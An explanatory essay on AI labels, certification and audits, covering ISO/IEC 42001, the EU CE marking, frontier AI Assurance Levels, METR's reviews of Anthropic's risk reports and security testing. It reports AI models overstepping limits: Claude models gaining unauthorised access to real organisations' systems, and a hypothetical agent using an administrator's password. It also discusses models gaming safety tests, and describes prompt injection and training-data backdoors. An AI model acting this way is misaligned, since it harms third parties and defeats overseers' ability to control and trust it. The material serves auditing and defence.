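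In a hypothetical market for hiring tools, half the tools are good and half are bad. A good tool costs $80,000 to supply and is worth $100,000 to an employer, while a bad one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. An employer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $65,000. That doesn't cover the cost of a good tool, so the makers of good tools leave the market. Employers then realise that only bad tools remain and pay no more than $30,000. Nobody buys a good tool, although each sale would have left the buyer and seller a combined $20,000 better off.

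A free label that only good tools could get would solve this. An imperfect label can also help if it excludes enough bad tools. If every good tool has the label and so does a share *r* of the bad ones, a labelled tool is worth (100,000 + 30,000*r*) / (1 + *r*) dollars on average. This is above $80,000 only while *r* is below 0.4. At that limit, 71% of labelled tools are good, but if *r* rises any further, the makers of good tools leave the market again. If the audit costs each maker $10,000, the limit on *r* falls to 1/6.

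When bad suppliers can make the same declaration as good ones without penalty, *r* is 1 and the label is useless. A declaration therefore needs a penalty for false claims. Arnold and colleagues suggested that FactSheets could form the basis of service-level agreements, which are contracts that commit a supplier to a standard of performance. A supplier that must refund customers if its tool misses the declared accuracy has a good reason not to inflate the figure.

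### The case for letting suppliers test themselves

A FactSheet is modeled on the *supplier's declaration of conformity*, which is common in industries such as telecommunications. In this declaration, the maker gives a written assurance, usually based on its own tests, that its product meets a standard. Arnold and colleagues adapted this into a form with questions about purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage. They filled it in for two fictitious services, one that checks fingerprints and one that finds trending topics on social media.

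They recognised that suppliers might choose test conditions that flatter the product, so they proposed standardising the measures and the conditions. If the specification were precise enough, customers could repeat the test, and the industry could avoid what they called the "onerous requirement of third-party testing". For example, a customer could check a fingerprint checker's claimed false non-match rate if the supplier stated the threshold and the version of the public dataset used, whereas a claim that it is "99% accurate" is too vague to check. A very different result would be good evidence that the declaration was wrong.

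Repeating a test, like watching a company's staff repeat a calculation, doesn't reveal a biased choice of data. A service with a true accuracy of 90% will score a little above or below that on any one test. If its developer tries ten test sets of 500 cases each and reports only the best score, that score will typically be about 92%. A customer who repeats the test on the same cases will get 92% again.

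Fixed public tests prevent that kind of selection, but developers can train on them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Many customers also couldn't run the tests. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that buyers in many businesses lack the expertise to evaluate AI services. A buyer could hire a specialist, but that would be outside testing again, with the customer paying for it.

A supplier may add results to a published FactSheet but may not remove any, and must issue a new version whenever the service changes. This is useful because it keeps published bad results visible, but it doesn't reveal results that the supplier never published. Suppliers could remedy this by registering their tests before running them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

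Arnold and colleagues wanted the system to be voluntary at first, partly because they thought that requiring outside checks before the requirements had matured could hold back a new industry. They expected third-party certification later, but probably only for regulated business uses, public-sector systems and services with the highest stakes. They compared this to the rules for children's toys in the United States, where the maker's word isn't enough and an approved laboratory must test the product.

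### What became of the US health-software label

The United States tried compulsory disclosure for AI in hospitals. The rule, HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the federal health department that certifies electronic patient record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so a condition of certification affects most hospitals.

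From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 facts about it, which the HTI-1 rule called *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about medical AI, lists among them who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to publish information about how they managed the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the software had to let selected users edit the attributes and export feedback on the tool, with details such as the date and the action taken.

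HTI-1 required developers to disclose these facts but set no minimum performance. A hospital could learn from the table that a sepsis alert missed many cases, but it had to decide for itself whether to switch the alert on.

ONC initially promoted the label. *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which it published, urged doctors and nurses to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would "fully remove" these AI disclosures. The removal was one of seven planned revisions to the programme's 60 certification criteria, and another 34 criteria would be dropped altogether, according to ONC's summary of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a letter that compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

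The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. It removed only 14 criteria, as ONC had backed down on removing 20 others, but it kept the proposed change to the AI label. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the risk-management requirements, including monitoring for drift. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the label will have lasted just under two years.

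ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The government also estimates savings of $1.55 billion from HTI-5 as a whole. That figure assumes savings of $108.1 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7%, and isn't specific to the AI label, so it doesn't show what the label cost.

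The first reason is true but incomplete. A doctor on a night shift won't read 31 facts about a sepsis alert. But a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the table's main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software. These staff needed the table before the tool went live, and could later compare it with what the tool did.

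Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so that review isn't a full substitute. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports a warning that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for AI inside certified records, which more than 96% of US hospitals use. A hospital can still require the 31 items in its purchase contract and ask for them again at every update. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this more easily than small rural hospitals.

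The health IT certificate will remain. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, describes it as an indication that the technology is secure and functional. Software with a predictive tool will be able to carry the same certificate in January 2027 as it did a year earlier, even though certification will require much less disclosure. A buyer would have to look up the rules for each year to notice the change.

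Even a complete label from the developer would leave out how a tool performs in practice. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, which is running in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 out of every 38). No label written before the pilot could have included that 58% figure. It may partly reflect the system's design, since a developer can set such a system to approve only the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

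### ISO/IEC 42001

The main certificate for an organisation's AI work is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. A company that adopts it sets up an *AI management system*, which is a set of policies, responsibilities and records. BSI, which sells certification, says the standard provides defined roles, a stated purpose and prohibited uses for each AI system, board oversight of risks, and a record of decisions.

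DQS, another certifier, describes a two-stage audit. Auditors of management systems generally use the first stage to review documents and check whether the company is ready, and the second to check whether staff follow the procedures. A company that passes gets a certificate, and the certifier returns periodically to check the company again. Since 2025, certifiers have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006.

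ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not require the certifier to measure whether a particular model is accurate or fair. For example, suppose a company's procedures require a bias test and a risk committee decision before each release. The test of its new hiring tool gives women an impact ratio of 0.6. The committee records the result, judges the risk acceptable and sets a date to review it. An auditor might well question that judgement, but the standard largely leaves the company to decide how much risk to accept. The company could keep its certificate because it followed its procedures.

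An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system, not anyone's skill. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that this is true even for a self-employed developer, who can count as an "organisation". Companies can also seek certification for only part of their business, so a customer should check that the scope on the certificate includes the product on offer.

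The certificate is still useful evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and that the company keeps records. Both would make a later audit of the hiring tool much easier. BSI has an interest in promoting the standard, but it acknowledges that the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any particular regulation.

### The CE marking in Europe

Modulos, which sells AI governance software, warns that many European companies are pursuing ISO/IEC 42001 certification to comply with the EU's AI Act, although the certificate covers an organisation and the Act regulates products. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, is meant to connect the two through a management system whose sole purpose is to make each product comply. ISMS.online, another compliance vendor, says an ISO certificate can't replace the CE marking a company needs to sell a high-risk AI system in the EU.

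The CE mark already appears on toys and phone chargers. To use it on a high-risk AI system, the developer must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The developer then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the mark.

Under Article 43 of the Act, developers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions and credit scoring. Many people would assume instead that an official or an independent laboratory had tested the system. Developers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own systems only if they fully apply official European standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a *notified body*, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. AI that is a safety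 component of a regulated product, such as a lift, goes through the procedure for that product.

If a notified body was responsible for assessing an AI system, the body's identification number follows the letters CE in the mark. A hiring tool that carries only the letters CE has passed an assessment by its own developer.

The CE marking is therefore mostly a supplier's declaration, but it has legal force. Authorities can demand the documents behind it and fine a developer whose system doesn't comply. The developer must also repeat the assessment after substantially changing the system. In the market for hiring tools described earlier, the threat of a fine would discourage some makers of bad tools from claiming the label, though how many would depend on how often authorities check.

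These duties have not yet started. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until the duties start, a CE mark on a product that contains AI normally refers to other European laws, such as those on medical devices or electrical safety.

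### How people read labels

Researchers disagree on whether labels increase trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, reviews some of the earlier work. In 2008, Kim and colleagues found that labels had no effect, perhaps because participants didn't know what the labels meant, but in 2016 they found that seals on shopping websites increased trust.

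Studies of AI labels have had mixed results. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased both their trust in AI and their willingness to use it. In interviews with another 12 people, the label eased worries about privacy more than worries about the AI's performance. A 2024 study by Wischnewski and colleagues found that AI certification labels had no effect.

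A possible explanation is a "tipping point". According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels have the most effect on systems that seem moderately trustworthy and less on those at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes a slightly different version, in which labels raise trust until a system seems trustworthy enough and then have no further effect. The two versions differ on systems that seem very untrustworthy, where a label would have less effect under the first but would still raise trust under the second. It would be useful to know which is right, because if a label can make a dubious product seem trustworthy, the worst developers have the most to gain from one.

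A label may also affect opinions about things it doesn't cover. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then asked them about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how they judged three specific scenarios, but it led them to rate the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, though they had not used it. The two sets of guidelines differed in more than that word, so the word may not explain the whole effect. The experiment could also have missed a small effect on the scenarios, because a study of this size with two equal groups would usually detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not one much smaller.

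Warning labels can change what people think of an AI system without doing much to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to take their side. Some saw no label, some were told only that they were talking to an AI, and others were told that the chatbot was sycophantic, with or without a description of the possible effects. The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The sycophancy warning reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The larger reduction means that about 57% of people who saw no label trusted the chatbot's morals more than the average person who saw the warning did. The warnings had little effect on how susceptible people were to the chatbot's advice.

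These experiments mostly measure whether a label raises or lowers trust, but neither change is good in itself. A label is useful if it leads people to rely more on good systems and less on bad ones. To test that, researchers could give people accurate labels for a good hiring tool and a bad one, then count how often they follow each tool's recommendations when it is right and when it is wrong.

### The minimum a label should include

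If calling a car's AI "trustworthy" can make it seem easier to use, a one-word seal may lead people to believe more than the auditor found. A label should have at least seven items, filled in below for an imaginary hiring tool.

| Item | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **System version** | Version 4.2, with the cut-offs set on 3 March 2026 | An employer buys version 5 and assumes the result still applies |
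| **Use** | Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs | An employer uses the tool to reject applicants for finance jobs |
| **Criteria** | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 by sex and by race, based on 4,000 real applicants | A reader takes "fair" to mean that the tool picks the best people |
| **Test date** | 10–28 March 2026 | A reader mistakes the date of the certificate for the date of the test |
| **Auditor** | The firm's name, and whether it ran the tests or checked the developer's | A reader takes a self-assessment for an outside test |
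| **Exclusions** | Age, disability, accuracy and security | A reader assumes that the auditor looked at everything |
| **Expiry** | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the model or the cut-offs change | The seal stays on a website for years |

A badge is too small for all seven items, but it could show the version, the use and the expiry date, and link to the rest on a page that the auditor controls. The auditor could then mark the label as expired or withdrawn even if the developer left the badge on its website.

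## Which safety questions do these audits leave out, and who examines them?

Tests of accuracy and bias cover much of what can go wrong with a hiring tool, because the tool only produces a score and an employer makes the decision. They cover much less for an AI agent, which acts on its own. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to reset passwords, answer staff questions and free up disk space. An auditor sends it 1,000 ordinary requests, and it passes because it handles 970 correctly and does equally well for men and women.

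The agent could still be dangerous. Once in every 5,000 requests, it might delete a live patient database instead of an old backup. It might write working malware for any employee who asks. When it lacks permission for a task, it might find an administrator's password and use it to finish the work, and the auditor would count that task as a success.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A score based only on how often the model found the flag would miss these actions. Nine in 43 is not the rate for ordinary customers, because AISI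 had deliberately allowed internet access and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

### Why a good average can hide a rare failure

Deleting a database once in 5,000 requests lowers the hospital agent's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. The margin of error on 970 correct results out of 1,000 is about 1.1 points, so the auditor could not detect that drop in the average. There is also an 82% chance that the agent deletes no databases during the 1,000 tests.

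If the auditor sees no deletions, it is still possible to calculate how common they could be. Let *p* be the chance of a deletion on each request. The chance of getting through *n* independent requests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so *p* is about 3/n. With 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. An agent that failed this often would delete about 30 databases in every 10,000 requests, but it would still pass the 1,000-request test one time in 20. The auditor would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

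The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor wrote 100 requests and reworded each one ten times, the 1,000 tests might contain little more information than 100, and the bound could be nearer 3%. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, that the agent doesn't change afterwards, and that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor misses half of all deletions, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

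An auditor can find rare failures faster by creating conditions in which they seem likely, such as a nearly full disk and two databases with similar names. If the agent deletes a database in such a test, that is a good reason to fix the agent, but the failure rate under those conditions doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Developers can also search their records for past failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that this search had missed. The company discovered the omission only while gathering material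 to share with METR, the non-profit that tests AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. The first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, so four in 481 million is not the rate at which Claude breaks into systems. The four incidents also weren't independent, because they all occurred in tests built by the same evaluation partner.

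The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works. But a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. So even if Anthropic didn't tune the search to those four, the search could have missed about as many incidents as it found.

### What developers disclose

Customers can find out little about how most AI agents were tested for safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these developers may have tested their agents without publishing the results, so the figures measure disclosure rather than how much testing took place.

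*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' reports on their own models with evaluations by outsiders. Developers reported little on subjects such as bias and environmental impact, and their reporting had declined in some areas. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. But more outside testing would not fill every gap, because an outsider with black-box access can't find out where the training data came from or what the developer paid the people who moderated it.

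*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers of large models out of 100 for how much they disclose, so a high score doesn't prove that their models are safe. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed some of the questions and added new companies, so the fall doesn't show that each company became more secretive.

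Outside testers also tend to examine models more than the companies that develop them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), reviewed the field as of December 2025. It found that most assessments examined what a model could do or, increasingly, how it tended to behave. Few examined the safeguards around the model or how the company made decisions about risk. Most assessments were also done only once, although developers often updated their systems afterwards.

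### Why audit the whole company?

*Frontier AI Auditing* is a proposal by Brundage and dozens of co-authors, many of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI. It covers developers of "frontier" systems, which it defines as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best, but not companies that only use such systems. Such an audit would therefore examine the developer of the hospital's agent, and the hospital would still have to check how its own staff had set the agent up.

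The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse; unintended behaviour, such as deleting important files; poor information security, which could let someone steal a model; and harms that emerge when people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It found that leading developers' safety policies fully covered only information security, and that California's and New York's laws on frontier AI left out harms from interaction altogether.

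Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole because an auditor who assesses one product correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which they call an *abstraction error*. For example, the public version of the hospital's agent could pass every test while the developer's engineers use a more capable version with wider permissions on the company's own computers. A mistake there could do more damage, but an audit of the public product would miss that risk.

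A developer can also change the public product without changing the model, for example by connecting the agent to a new tool or relaxing a filter the week after the audit. Safe parts can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses to write malware in a single conversation might still help write it if another program splits the job into small, harmless-looking requests.

To avoid these errors, an auditor would look at three parts of the company. The first is its full range of models and systems, including unreleased ones. The second is its computing hardware, which can reveal activity missing from its documents. For example, if the company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month but its records account for only 70, the other 30 might include an undisclosed training run. The third is governance, such as who can delay a release and whether staff feel able to report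 a problem.

An audit of released products would not cover the AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of companies more promising than checks on a single model at its release.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

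An AAL describes how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. A high-level audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. Each level requires more access and time than the one below, and the auditor has to take less on trust. The costs below are rough estimates from *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| Level | Access | Time | What the auditor still assumes | Cost |
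|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Queries to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2** | Some access to model internals, samples of logs and training data, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Months at least | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
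| **AAL-3** | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4** | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Continuous | Nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year |

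At AAL-1, the auditor of the hospital's agent could switch off the safety filters and test whether the underlying model can write malware. The auditor might also read the developer's safety policy and ask senior staff who is responsible for it. These checks could expose an obvious danger or a glaring contradiction, but they would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and they would not detect deliberate concealment. The auditor could honestly conclude that it found no evidence of a certain ability in three weeks of testing.

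At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly. They rerun some of the developer's tests, check that the model under audit is the one customers use, and compare the written release procedure with records of real releases. These checks can catch a developer that reported only its best results or skipped a step under pressure. They can miss a secret model, because the auditor sees only a sample of the company's work.

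An AAL-3 audit is more like permanent supervision. The auditor follows major training runs and releases as they happen and can interview anyone relevant. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor. A company would find it difficult to hide a training run if the records of computing use were good enough, though it could still defeat the audit by compromising the monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 applies when the auditor must assume that a well-funded company, or a government, is trying to cheat. Several independent teams would check the hardware and destroy some samples to look for tampering. They would also pay whistleblowers who reported hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

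The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These developers might, for example, be companies that had built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. The proposal expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment starting soon, so it also calls for research and pilot projects.

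At every level, an audit report would list the conditions under which its findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. If a company withheld information without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

### Cost, expertise and feasibility

AVERI, Brundage's institute, has to persuade companies that such audits are worth the money. Even AAL-3 would probably be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but $300,000 could be a serious burden for a small firm that has built something new on another company's model. To limit the cost, the proposal would match the audit level to the risk and automate some of the work. Even then, according to the proposal, audits will always cost something, so a responsible developer that pays for them could be at a disadvantage if its competitors don't.

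Qualified people may be harder to find than money. One audit might need specialists in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning, as well as someone who understands how companies make decisions. The proposal suggests that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, but this wouldn't increase the number of specialists available.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic had promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them, so the comparison seems too generous. But an outsider that can't stop a release can still find mistakes and, if the company allows it, publish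 a disagreement.

A more basic problem is that auditors may have no settled standards to audit against, as Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could prove true or false. Researchers have no agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because it learned to game the test during training. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop better standards.

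Auditors could reply that they can already confirm that a company ran the tests it described or followed its own rules before a release. That would be useful but, like a management-system certificate, it would not show that the model is safe. Cotra's objection is therefore much stronger against an audit that declares a model safe than against one that checks whether the company did what it said.

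### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to reach a confident conclusion about safety. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and the main concern is that it could cause a catastrophe, perhaps while working inside the company that built it.

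Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour without anyone noticing. It considers some narrower kinds of misalignment more plausible, but argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent them from causing a catastrophe. The report also lists reasons these claims might be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its failure rate in tests is not a reliable guide to its failure rate in real use.

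In October, METR published an outside review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's argument and did not test the models themselves. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after the company commented and kept all its conclusions.

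The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give its models good aims. This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but that reason for confidence disappears as models improve.

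Establishing what a model can't do is also becoming harder. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

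Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A clean result provides little reassurance if the test would rarely detect a problem. Suppose an auditor initially sees a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned. If the tests would catch this 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 8%. In the second case, the auditor can still think the model is probably fine, but the tests have added little evidence for that.

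METR's criticism has led to changes before. METR found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the report accordingly (METR, 2026).

In November, METR published a second review of the August report. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access than before, including to extensive non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

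The extra access made METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. For the October review, the reviewers had seen only one report, but readers could see METR's full text. In November the reviewers had seen far more evidence, much of which readers had to take on trust.

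## What would a security audit of an AI system have to test?

A hospital's AI agent could handle a million ordinary requests safely and still delete a database when an attacker sends it the right message. Accuracy measures a system's average performance on the cases it normally handles. An attacker looks for the worst case and can exploit it repeatedly, so it hardly matters that an ordinary user would never type it.

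The average share of attacks blocked can also mislead. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of malicious messages. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 different messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and one who tries 300 has a 95% chance. Real attackers may do better, because they learn from their failures. A security auditor should therefore report how long the testers tried, how skilled they were and what access they had. A customer learns more from reading that two specialists with full access tried for three weeks and failed than from reading that the filter blocks 99% of attacks.

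### Altered inputs and hidden instructions

Anyone who can send an input to an AI system can try altering that input to mislead the system. Small changes to the pixels can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and a fraudster might adjust the details of a payment until the bank's software stops flagging it. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues counted resistance to such changes as part of security.

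To measure how well a system resists altered inputs, the auditor sets a limit on the change, such as how much each pixel may vary, and runs an automated search for changes within the limit that flip the system's answer. If the search finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. For some systems, the auditor can also prove that no change within the limit would alter a particular answer. But an attacker can exceed the limit. For example, a proof that a face recognition system tolerates small pixel changes doesn't cover a photograph of the same person in sunglasses.

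AI agents have an extra weakness because they receive instructions and information in the same form, as text. The hospital's agent might open a support ticket containing a sentence that tells it to send a file to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker can use all of the agent's permissions without breaking into anything. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*.

An auditor can test for it in a copy of the hospital's systems. The auditor puts harmless instructions into emails, tickets and shared documents, such as to create an empty file with a certain name, then checks the agent's logs to see how often it followed them. The result applies only to the wordings the auditor tried and the version of the model that was running. The agent might follow an instruction that is worded differently, or one it ignored before an update.

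Evidence about permissions stays valid longer. If the agent's account can't delete live databases, no hidden instruction can make the agent delete one through that account. The auditor can confirm this restriction by trying to delete a database on the copy with the agent's credentials. The auditor should also check whether the agent can reach anyone else's password.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train large language models partly on text from the public web, where outsiders can add or change pages. An attacker could plant documents there that teach a model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

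Earlier research had assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so this would make them harder to poison. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption with university colleagues. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than the percentage.

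The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more training text, up to 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the text that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

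The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered a rise of 50 enough to show noticeable damage, and the rises exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

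They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where somebody trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Phrases similar to the trigger rarely set it off, so an auditor who guessed almost the right words would usually still see the model refuse.

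The study's results mean that an auditor shouldn't be reassured when a developer says that only a tiny fraction of its data comes from untrusted sources. But they don't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. The largest model tested was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted this way would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

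Random sampling works well for finding missing records in an employer's file, but it is nearly useless for finding poisoned documents in training data. If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1.6% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Guessing the trigger is no easier. If it could be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities. An auditor who could test a million every second would need about four years to try them all, and a real trigger might not be three words long.

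The auditor can get better evidence from how the developer handles its data. The developer should know where each source came from and who could change it, and should screen every document automatically. To test the screening, the auditor could add marked, harmless documents to a copy of the raw data and count how many the filters remove. Even if the filters removed them all, they could still miss poisoned documents that don't resemble the test ones.

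### Backdoors that testing can't find

A dishonest developer has more ways to tamper with a model than an outsider who edits web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier sees the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The bank tests it on past applications that the company hasn't seen and finds it as accurate as promised.

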